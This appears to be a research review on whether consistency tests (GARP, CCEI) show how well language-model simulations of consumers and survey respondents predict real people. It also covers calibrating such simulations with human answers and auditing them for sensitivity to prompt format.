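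A simulated person can follow its stated attitude too closely. In one human study, people disclosed more when a website displayed a link to its privacy policy. Li and colleagues based a test of simulated people on that study. When the persona described general attitudes to privacy, at least 99 of every 100 simulated people entered false information whether or not the link was there. When the persona was tailored to the situation, all 100 entered false information without the link, but only 21 did so with it. This second group reacted to the link as real people had, although the first applied its distrust more consistently.

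## Do more consistent simulations predict real people better?

Training a forecasting model on perfectly consistent artificial shoppers can help it predict people who are much less consistent. In *GARP-EFM*, Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev tested this with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that extends series of numbers roughly as a language model extends text. It forecasts the quantities a person will buy next from the prices and quantities of their earlier purchases and the prices they will face next, without adopting a persona or answering questions.

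### Learning from artificial shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 budgets for three goods. For each budget, a program divided the money at random and redrew if the purchase and the shopper's earlier ones together violated GARP. The shoppers had no other tastes, so they were consistent only because of this check. The researchers trained Chronos-2 on 40,000 of the shoppers and used the rest to check its progress.

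They then tested it on the 154 people in Ahn and co-authors' investment experiment, few of whom satisfied GARP. They gave the model each person's first 35 rounds and had it forecast up to 15 more. Its training data included no human choices. The table gives the average distance between the forecast bundle and the one the person chose.

| Rounds forecast | Random bundle | Chronos-2 before training | Chronos-2 after training | Reduction in error |
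|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The 31 percent figure is the least reliable because it depends on a single round per person. The trained model's error was about 14 over every span, so the improvement is larger over one round because the untrained model did unusually badly over that span. A reduction of 17 to 18 percent is a better summary.

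Over ten rounds, training improved the forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33. Each person's CCEI had a correlation of 0.456 with how accurately the trained model forecast that person. On an accuracy scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, forecasts averaged 0.723 for the 20 people who satisfied GARP and 0.688 for everyone else.

That correlation shows that consistent people were easier to forecast. It does not show that consistent simulations are more accurate, because the CCEI measures the real person's consistency, not the simulation's. Aguiar and Kashaev report the correlation only for the trained model, so consistent people may be easier for any forecaster to predict, trained or not. They suggest testing the model's own forecasts against GARP but report no such test, so we don't know whether training made the forecasts more consistent or whether the most consistent forecasts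 were the most accurate.

### Was consistency the useful ingredient?

The training could have taught Chronos-2 things besides consistency. The model was trained on thousands of examples in which a fixed budget tied together three prices and three quantities, and it could have learned only that arithmetic. The experiment cannot show whether it learned consistency or just the arithmetic, because Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the untrained one and with random bundles. They did not train a control on shoppers who respond to prices but choose inconsistently.

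Such a control would be easy to make by switching off the GARP check. Shoppers who divide their money at random still buy less of a good when its price rises, because the same money buys fewer units. With $100 to spend on three goods, they spend an average of a third on each, so if a good's price doubles from $2 to $4, their average purchase falls from 16.7 units to 8.3. If training on these shoppers reduced the error by 15 percent, budget arithmetic would explain most of the gain, while a reduction of only 5 percent would leave more of the gain to be explained by consistency.

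The random bundles are also an easy benchmark to beat. Random guesses miss partly because they vary, so always predicting an even split of the money would do at least as well on average. Adding that prediction to the table would make the results easier to interpret.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that economic structure can help as a prior, a starting assumption that a person's own history then refines. Isaiah Andrews and colleagues similarly found that economic models of risky choice carried over to new settings better than flexible algorithms did. A consistent forecaster can also predict inconsistent people well, because when their errors are unpredictable, imitating them only adds more error to the forecast.

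### Steady answers and single choices

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, shows the same advantage. The researchers had 2,907 Americans read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied the main character's income, age at death, health and hardship at work. The researchers then told GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, that it was an adult American and gave it the same pairs. The model could not have memorized the results, because nobody had published them yet.

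Two people who read the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 68 percent when it reasoned first. The model's answer was therefore a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's answer was.

Much of that advantage comes from answering more consistently. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model when answering directly and 6 percent with reasoning. They estimate that in an average pair, 20 percent of people really preferred the less popular life. After adjusting for noise, they find that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference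 in 86 percent of pairs when answering directly and 92 percent with reasoning, although both figures are uncertain by 12 or 13 percentage points.

The model predicts single choices well but would be a poor replacement for the whole sample, because it leaves out minority choices. The twin that always chose a shopper's favorite brand has the same problem.

### Better guesses, worse valuations

Abdel Haq and colleagues also used the choices to estimate how much income each feature of a life was worth, which is closer to what market researchers want from simulated consumers. Across the 28 basic stories, the valuations from GPT-5.4's direct answers rose one for one with people's, and the human valuations accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the model's. The model overvalued a longer life by 44 percent and undervalued avoiding hardship at work by 32 percent, but neither gap was statistically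 significant.

With reasoning, the model overvalued a longer life by 126 percent and avoiding hardship by 75 percent. Yet this version was more consistent than the one that answered directly. It repeated its choices more often, and a single set of weights on the stories' features explained 59 percent of the variation in its choices, compared with 52 percent for the direct version and 20 percent for people. It came closest to maximizing one utility function but was a worse guide to how people trade income against years of life.

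The direct version also had an obvious inconsistency. It favored one of the two positions on the page, while people favored the other, and its bias was about five times as strong as theirs. The researchers had randomized the order, so its bias largely averaged out of the valuations.

They ran the same tests on six other OpenAI models, so their results are the closest thing to a comparison of consistency and accuracy across simulators. The table lists all eight versions from most to least repeatable.

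| Version | Correlation with its own repeated choice | Correlation with a person's choice | Majority preference identified | Error in value of a longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.876 | 0.356 | 92% | +126% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.864 | 0.329 | 85% | −31% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.832 | 0.326 | 86% | +44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.803 | 0.259 | 70% | −72% |
| o3 | 0.787 | 0.356 | 97% | +42% |
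| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.781 | 0.268 | 73% | −51% |
| o4-mini | 0.618 | 0.295 | 91% | +21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.596 | 0.279 | 87% | −5% |

Across the eight versions, the steadier ones tended to agree with people more often (the correlation between the first two columns is 0.49). This is partly because random answers lower a model's agreement with anyone. The relationship disappears after adjusting for noise, with a correlation of −0.13 between repeatability and the share of majority preferences identified.

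GPT-4o gave the least repeatable answers but identified the majority's preference about as often as GPT-5.4 did when asked directly. A researcher could recover much of GPT-4o's lost accuracy by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer.

For the value of a longer life, by contrast, steadier versions tended to be further from people, with a correlation of 0.68 between repeatability and the size of the error. With only eight versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so none of these three figures is firm. They also concern repeatability rather than choice axioms, and a model could break the axioms by giving the same circular answers every time.

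Information about the individual didn't help much either. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes, its choices changed noticeably. Their correlation with the respondent's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.356 for direct answers but fell from 0.356 to 0.331 with reasoning. The model's choices also became less repeatable, both with and without reasoning.

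### Twins that are too rational

Some simulations are inaccurate because they avoid human mistakes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions. The researchers gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1 to create a digital twin, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

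The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20. On a scale where 1 means a twin's answers match the person's exactly, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they simulated did not, and they showed stronger quantitative intuition. In a new experiment, they failed to reproduce the decoy effect and the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes. Both effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so on this task a twin that ignored the added product would follow that axiom more closely but predict shoppers worse.

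The twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment that their training data probably included, but not in a new one. A researcher who ran only the classic experiment would have concluded that they shared the human bias.

Peng and colleagues did not calculate axiom scores, so the twins could have been inconsistent in other ways. When they lowered GPT-4.1's temperature from 0.7 to zero, which makes its answers vary less between runs, the correlation with people rose from 0.197 to 0.232. None of the alternatives they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall.

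The modest correlations partly reflect how hard the task was. The researchers trained a conventional machine-learning algorithm on the same personal information, plus other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The algorithm needed data from about 180 people to match the twins, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. Even a perfectly consistent twin would have been limited by the personal information it was given.

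### Correct averages with too little variety

Steadiness does more harm when a company wants to forecast a whole market, because the forecast needs the right spread of behavior. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had 11 models repeat nine experiments on business decisions such as how much stock to order. They checked whether each simulation reproduced the main effect that the original researchers had found in people. They also measured how far its answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution (the Wasserstein distance).

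The models often reproduced the effects. In one experiment, people had to order stock before they knew the demand. People typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nearly all the models did the same. But human orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while orders from four of the strongest models clustered on a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the distance from the human distribution in four of the nine experiments.

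To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used another language model to score the reasoning behind each decision for three habits. The habit most consistently associated with a poor match was repeating the same action because the situation was uncertain. People reacted to recent results and changed their minds, often unwisely, while the simulated managers settled on a number and kept it, a pattern the researchers call "excessive consistency". This habit would not lower a score on a consistency test, since always giving the same answer to the same problem produces no contradictions.

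Zhang and colleagues added randomness to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 by adjusting its temperature and other sampling settings, which reduced its distance from the human distributions by 12 to 76 percent, depending on the experiment. Peng and colleagues found the reverse when they lowered the temperature, but the results are compatible because Peng and colleagues were predicting individuals, while Zhang and colleagues were matching a distribution. The best settings differed between experiments, and Zhang and colleagues needed human data to find them. High temperatures also produced more unusable replies.

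An auction experiment shows that a realistic average can hide a lack of variety in simulated choices. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o and two Claude models play sellers who set a minimum price in each of 60 rounds. Each model played 40 sellers with the demographic details of real participants. Average profits were between 33.0 and 34.5 for the models and 32.8 for people, but the standard deviation of the minimum prices was between 8 and 12 for the models and 23 for people.

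Profits matched because the winning bidder paid the second-highest bid whenever that bid was above the minimum price, so with several bidders the minimum often made no difference. A platform that used these simulated sellers to study a new fee might predict the average profit correctly but misjudge how many sellers set a minimum price too high to sell anything. When Feng and colleagues showed the models records of real people's decisions, the gap narrowed but did not close.

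### What random players add

In a simulated group, individual errors can cancel out or hide one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment in which players on a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbors. Two cooperating neighbors earned 7 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, while the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors earned nothing.

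Nine language models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the one that came closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, so some of its success at the group level comes from that selection. Cooperation declined early and then leveled off in both the human and simulated groups.

The simulated players matched people less well individually. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29 percent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. After defecting in a round, they also responded to their neighbors' cooperation in the opposite direction from people.

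The researchers then replaced 20 percent of the simulated players with ones that chose at random, because some of the original participants may have played without a strategy. On the second network, where some players had many more neighbors than others, the correlation between simulated and human cooperation over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74. On the grid, the typical error in predicting whether a player who had just cooperated would do so again fell from 0.40 to 0.26.

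Adding random players therefore made this population less consistent but more accurate in some respects. It did not correct the underlying rule, and the response after defection was still in the wrong direction. On the second network, it even made the spread of individual cooperation rates slightly less like the human spread. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that a simple model in which every player cooperated at random, at the average human rate, matched the human spread on that network better than the language model did, with or without the random players.

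Simulated survey answers can have the same problem even when their internal consistency looks right. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used Cronbach's alpha to compare simulated and real answers to questionnaires about computers and mobile devices. This index rises toward 1 as a person's answers to related questions move together. Alpha was near 0.94 for the simulated respondents, within 0.02 of the human values, but the simulated respondents almost never used the lowest answer category.

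Alpha depends on the ratio between the variation in single answers and the variation in total scores. Both were too small in the simulated data, by similar proportions, so the ratio, and therefore alpha, barely changed.

The consequences were largest for the people it was most important for the questionnaire to identify. Among real respondents who had not used the internet in the past month, 78 percent of the answers about computers were in the lowest category, compared with 17 percent among personas with the same history. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) sensibly treats alpha as a diagnostic to compare with its human value, not as proof that a simulation is valid.

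### Consistent preferences that people do not have

Choices about time are an example of a preference that is orderly but wrong. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants and choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years, and the yearly interest rate from 5 to 200 percent. At 200 percent, the reward for waiting three more years was 27,000 tokens.

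GPT-3.5's chance of choosing the later reward depended only on the length of the wait, not on the interest rate. When both rewards arrived on the same date, the model did respond to the amounts. Goli and Singh conclude that its preferences were lexicographic, meaning that it ranked options by date first and considered the amount only when the dates were the same.

A subject who followed this rule strictly would pass any test of transitivity. If asked to divide a budget between money now and money later, they would take everything now, which also satisfies GARP. But people respond to interest rates. In the human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison, estimated yearly discount rates were all below 100 percent, so a typical participant would have waited for a reward that grew at 200 percent a year.

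The result is more surprising when compared with the budget experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 divided money between two dates very consistently but gave the dates almost equal weight, as a very patient person would. A bank that simulated savers with the first method would expect them to spend everything at once, while with the second it would expect them to save for almost any return. The bank could not detect this conflict from a high consistency score on either task.

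GPT-4's choices responded to interest rates but were much less patient than people's. Asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Goli and Singh conclude that language models are more useful for suggesting what might influence people's patience than for measuring it.

In some cases, inconsistency and inaccuracy appear together. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their discount rates varied so much between trials that the indifference points implied by their choices often differed from the theoretical ones by a factor of 100 to 400. People chose consistently more than 90 percent of the time. When both models reasoned before answering, a persona describing a heroin user made the smaller model more impulsive and the larger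 one less impulsive. The models' answers were too erratic to show a stable preference that could be compared with a person's.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have scored several simulators on choice axioms and checked whether those scores predict accuracy on the same human task. A few recent studies measure both repeatability and realism. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models playing security experts agreed only weakly with six real experts and were not very consistent with themselves, though the real experts also disagreed a great deal with one another.

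*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) covers 37 models, which would be enough for a useful correlation. It measures how repeatable their survey answers were and how well a classifier could distinguish their simulated respondents from real ones. The classifier's median score was 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and its lowest score for any model was 0.966. These scores vary too little to show much about whether models with more repeatable answers simulate people more realistically.

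A direct comparison would not be expensive. A researcher could take a budget experiment with published human choices, such as the Dutch panel's, and give the same budgets to simulators that differ in their model, prompt, temperature and personal information. The study would need 29 independent simulators for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between consistency and predictive accuracy, and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Several versions of one model would count as fewer independent simulators, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

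The researcher should calculate each simulator's CCEI from half of the budgets and its accuracy from the other half. Otherwise, one absurd answer could lower both scores and create a correlation by itself. Accuracy would also need two measures, one for how closely each twin matches its own person and one for how closely the simulated group matches the human distribution. Judging by the temperature results, more consistent simulators might match individuals better but the group distribution worse. The researcher should also plot accuracy against CCEI, because accuracy could be highest where simulators are about as consistent as people, and a correlation can miss that pattern.

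Simple rules, such as always splitting the money evenly, belong in the comparison too. A simulator that predicts people no better than such a rule has learned nothing useful about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that GARP results for language models depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject matter, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison on a second task before relying on it.

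Even a strong correlation would not show that consistency improves prediction, because more capable models may be both more consistent and better informed about people. To test whether consistency itself helps, a researcher could change one simulator's choices by the smallest amount that makes them satisfy GARP, then check whether they end up closer to the human choices. Random changes of the same size would serve as the control. This would resemble Bao's correction of the simulated pendulums, with GARP in place of the conserved quantity.

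## How should axiom tests be combined with human data?

The strongest argument for testing simulated people without human data is that, by Afriat's theorem, a GARP test covers everything that utility maximization implies about a set of purchases. A checklist of known biases can miss one that nobody thought of.

### Consistency as a training target

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews argues from this that developers could use the axioms to train models as well as test them. A developer would give the model a role and a batch of budgets, then penalize it by 1 − CCEI. The rice-and-beans purchases, with a CCEI of 0.8, would receive a penalty of 0.2. If training reduced the penalty to zero, the model's choices would fit some utility function, which the developer would not have to specify. Andrews would also describe the same budgets in several ways and count contradictions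 between the model's choices under different descriptions. This check could have exposed GPT-3.5's trouble with reworded prices.

A similar penalty applies to inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain. If it buys a ticket that pays $1 on each outcome at those odds, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues, who found that the consistency of a model's forecasts predicted their accuracy.

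The explanation for that finding doesn't carry over to simulated people. Tomorrow will be either wet or dry, so the true outcome obeys the rules of probability. Changing both forecasts to 50 percent reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50 in either case. But a real shopper's choices may violate GARP, so changing a simulated shopper's choices to satisfy it could move them further from the real shopper's.

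Andrews is concerned with models that forecast, rank and recommend, and does not claim that consistency is enough even for them. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have arbitrary beliefs and goals, so Andrews intends the penalties to supplement other training signals.

### What the penalty would do to a simulated person

The Dutch panel's average CCEI was 0.881, so a perfect simulation of its members would receive an average penalty of 0.119. A model that split every budget evenly would receive no penalty, so training on the penalty alone would favor that model over the perfect simulation.

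The digital twins that Peng and colleagues studied were already too well informed and too rational, even though the data on each person included answers to many cognitive tests. A consistency penalty does not reward a model for reproducing the gaps in a person's knowledge.

The choice of axioms also matters, as a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Someone who maximized expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, would choose the safer option in both pairs or the riskier option in both.

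Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people with their digital twins on the Allais effect and 11 other classic effects. People showed the Allais effect, with a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two versions of the question. The twins did not, because they all gave the same answer to both. Allais preferences can be transitive, so a penalty for circular choices would not rule them out. But a penalty for violating expected utility, which Andrews also describes, would train a model not to show an effect that people do.

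A small penalty might still help a model that also learns from people. Aguiar and Kashaev's forecaster, for example, predicted real investors better after training on artificial consistent shoppers. A developer could minimize

error in predicting human choices + w × (1 − CCEI),

where the weight w sets how much consistency counts. The developer would try several values of w, including zero, and keep the one that best predicted human choices left out of training. If zero won, the axioms would have added nothing useful. Either way, human data would settle how consistent the simulation should be.

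### Why success on one task does not guarantee the next

Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's match with people on one task, however good, cannot guarantee a correct answer on a related task, although many researchers rely on such matches. They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which model answers can replace human ones. First, the model's training data must not include the relevant tasks, or researchers will overestimate its ability on new tasks from its success on old ones. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

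The second condition can fail even when the errors are small. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both donate $20 on average, while a simulation gives $21 for Democrats and $19 for Republicans. If the groups are equally large, the overall average is right, but the simulation shows a false $2 difference between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. An analysis using those labels was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

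Reproducing known findings is weak evidence too if the model also produces effects that weren't found in people. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published studies in psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

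A model that matches people on one measure may not match them on other measures of even the same task. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, had five models repeat six published conjoint studies on political topics such as immigration and housing. Each simulated participant had a real participant's demographic details and saw the same options. In all 13 versions of the experiments, the options each model chose contained each feature about as often as the options people chose. The models usually got the direction right for around 70 percent of the effects or more, but they often got the size wrong. None met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices. Stronger models might do better than the mid-range ones tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Hung and colleagues conclude that, whatever the model,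 evidence for a modest claim, such as the direction of an effect, cannot justify a more demanding one, such as its size.

### Correcting a simulation with some human answers

Hullman and colleagues recommend calibration for research that aims to confirm a claim about people. The researcher asks some real people the question of interest, has the model predict the same people's answers, and uses the differences to correct the simulation. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the simplest version, for estimating an average:

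estimate = average model answer in the large sample + average of (human answer − model answer) in the shared sample.

The large sample contains people whose characteristics the researcher knows but whose answers nobody has collected. The shared sample contains people who did answer.

Suppose a company wants to know how much its customers would pay, on average, for an electric toothbrush. It asks four of them and has a model predict their answers.

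| Customer | Human answer | Model's answer | Human minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $30 | −$10 |
| 2 | $35 | $40 | −$5 |
| 3 | $25 | $35 | −$10 |
| 4 | $40 | $47 | −$7 |
| Average | $30 | $38 | −$8 |

The model's predictions for 10,000 other customers average $40, so the calibrated estimate is $40 − $8 = $32. This is $2 more than the four customers' own average because the model predicts that those four would pay $2 less than the other customers.

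A constant bias in the model does not change the estimate. If the model added $100 to every answer, the large-sample average would rise to $140, the average gap would change to −$108, and the estimate would still be $32. The model improves precision when the gaps vary less than the human answers do. In this example, the human answers range over $20 and the gaps over only $5. With a real model, the gaps would probably vary much more.

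The formula doesn't include the CCEI or any other consistency score. Suppose a second model predicts $40 for every customer. It could hardly be more consistent, but its calibrated estimate is $40 + ($30 − $40) = $30, the same estimate the company would get from the four human answers alone. A third model might give inconsistent answers on budget tests and still improve the estimate, provided it predicted higher amounts for customers who would pay more. Inconsistency matters here only if it makes the gaps more variable, which the researcher can measure directly.

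The method has several assumptions:

- Both samples represent the same population, either because the researcher drew them at random or because suitable weights correct for how people entered each one.
- The researcher records people's characteristics in the same way in both samples and uses the same model and prompt.
- Nobody trained or tuned the model on the answers in the shared sample.
- The shared sample is large enough to estimate the average gap reliably.

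Even then, the correction removes bias only on average over repeated samples, so any single estimate can still be wrong. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, gives no universal minimum number of human answers. The number needed depends on the response rate, how much people's answers vary and which subgroup the researcher is studying, among other things.

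Calibration also requires people to answer the actual question. It can make a survey cheaper, but it can't help with populations that nobody can survey, such as people who lived in the past.

### How much human data a simulation can save

If a model explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, and the sample of model answers is very large, n human answers give about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) would without the model. With an R² of 0.1, 100 human answers are worth about 111. With an R² of 0.4, they would be worth about 167, but results so far are closer to 111.

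Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, one of social attitudes and one of health. Conventional machine-learning models trained on survey data gave gains equivalent to 7 to 12 percent more respondents, and language models gave smaller gains. In a study that Hullman and colleagues describe, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions.

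A simple calculation may do just as well. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two field experiments that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. They gave some models data from a pilot sample of 20 percent of the participants and tested all the models on a held-out 60 percent.

Without the pilot data, models' predictions of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the held-back sample. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. One untrained model came close to the measured effects of all the Swedish treatments, but only because it predicted that about 2 percent of people would get vaccinated whatever the treatment.

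Training on the pilot brought the models' predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. But the models mostly copied the pilot's estimates of the treatment effects, including their random errors. The pilot estimate for the Swedish payment was 1.6 points, and the models that learned only from the pilot predicted 1.6 to 2.8. When Batistoni and colleagues used such predictions to calibrate the Swedish estimates, the gain was equivalent to adding up to 15 percent more participants. A standard regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines produced a gain within 3 percentage points of the best model's for every treatment.

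Digital twins should have an advantage because each one represents a known individual. Wang and colleagues tested this with twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Their standard was strict: human answers plus twins had to give at least the precision of the full human study. If a study has collected only a share s of its planned answers, the correlation r between twins and people must satisfy

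r² > 1 − s.

The researchers calculate the correlation r within each experimental condition, so a twin that reproduces the average difference between conditions does not raise r by doing so. If a study has 10 percent too few human participants, r must be above about 0.32 for extra twins to make up the shortfall. Across the 12 effects, the median r was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. The researchers drew 500 random samples for each effect, and no number of extra twins could have made up the shortfall in any of them.

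The twins did reproduce some averages well. In a study of framing, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was only 0.003. Randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the people in each condition would preserve the average effect but remove all information about individuals. Reassigning whole twins to different people would also leave every consistency score (CCEI) and the full distribution of scores unchanged, even though each twin would then represent the wrong person.

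These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so Wang and colleagues also tested newer models. They used a question that should suit the models better, which was how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.222. The largest reduction in variance from any model was 6.9 percent, equivalent to adding about 7 percent more participants. Even that figure relied on a setting the researchers had tuned using the full human sample.

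### Auditing the setup

Some of a simulation's results may come from details that have nothing to do with people, such as the prompt's formatting. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of simulated players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Both players had the persona of a strategic person who wants to maximize their payoff. With GPT-5.2, the players cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph, but 23.0 percent of the time when the same content was written as a bulleted list.

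The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Interaction increased the effect of format for three of the four models. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, and by 75 points when two copies played each other and each one's choices affected the other's.

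Checking whether a simulation's choices change with the persona's format requires no human data, and the results are easier to interpret than a GARP violation. No human participant reads a description of themselves before playing, so this sensitivity has no human counterpart, and a large effect is a fault in the simulation. Sensitivity to a question's wording, by contrast, may be realistic, because real people also change their answers when the wording changes.

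Ye and colleagues propose a five-step audit. Researchers state their claim, list the design choices that might affect it, decide in advance what results would uphold it, report what changed, and narrow the claim accordingly. The audit separates choices that are part of the phenomenon from those that are only part of the software. In a simulation of online echo chambers, for example, the results should depend on how many like-minded friends people have, but not on whether their biographies contain bullet points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, argues that the audit should be stricter when a simulation supports a policy than when it only suggests a hypothesis.

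A simulation can pass such an audit and still be inaccurate. DeepSeek's simulated players behaved fairly consistently across formats, but that doesn't show that people would cooperate as often as those players did. Ye and colleagues accept that testing this requires a separate comparison with human behavior.

### An order for the tests

Researchers should start with the checks that need no new human answers, since these can rule out a bad simulator before anyone pays for a survey. Only a comparison with people can give a reason to trust a simulator that passes.

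1. Decide whether the test concerns one persona, the model itself or a simulated population, and whether the simulator can see its earlier answers. To test a persona, keep its description fixed and score its answers separately from those of other personas.

2. Check the test's power against random choice and against the mistakes the simulator seems likely to make. If the power is low, use fewer goods, more trips or budgets that cross more often.

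3. Look for errors that almost nobody in the target population would make. For example, offer the same phone from the same shop at $300 and $350, side by side. The display has to be clear, because real people do choose the worse of two deals when the difference is buried in the small print. Then rewrite the persona as a paragraph, a list and a table, and check that its choices stay roughly the same. Failing either check is a strong reason to reject the simulator, but passing is only weak evidence in its favor. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models passed a test like the first.

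4. Compare the simulator's violations with those of real people who faced the same budgets in the same wording. Published experiments may supply the human data, though the model may have seen them in training. Compare the full range of scores and the kinds of mistakes as well as the averages. Too much consistency is a reason not to use the simulator for market shares, but not necessarily to discard it.

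5. Test its predictions on human answers that played no part in building or adjusting it. Hullman and colleagues describe a way to make this test representative, which is to list all the situations of interest and choose at random which ones to put to people. Accuracy in those situations is then a fair estimate of accuracy in the rest. The test should match the intended claim, so a company that wants to set a price has to check the size of the response to price as well as its direction. It should also include simple competitors, such as an even split of the budget or a regression on a few survey questions. If the simulator beats them, the researcher can use it in a calibrated estimate, with new human answers as the shared sample. If it doesn't, the simpler method can take its place in the same formula.
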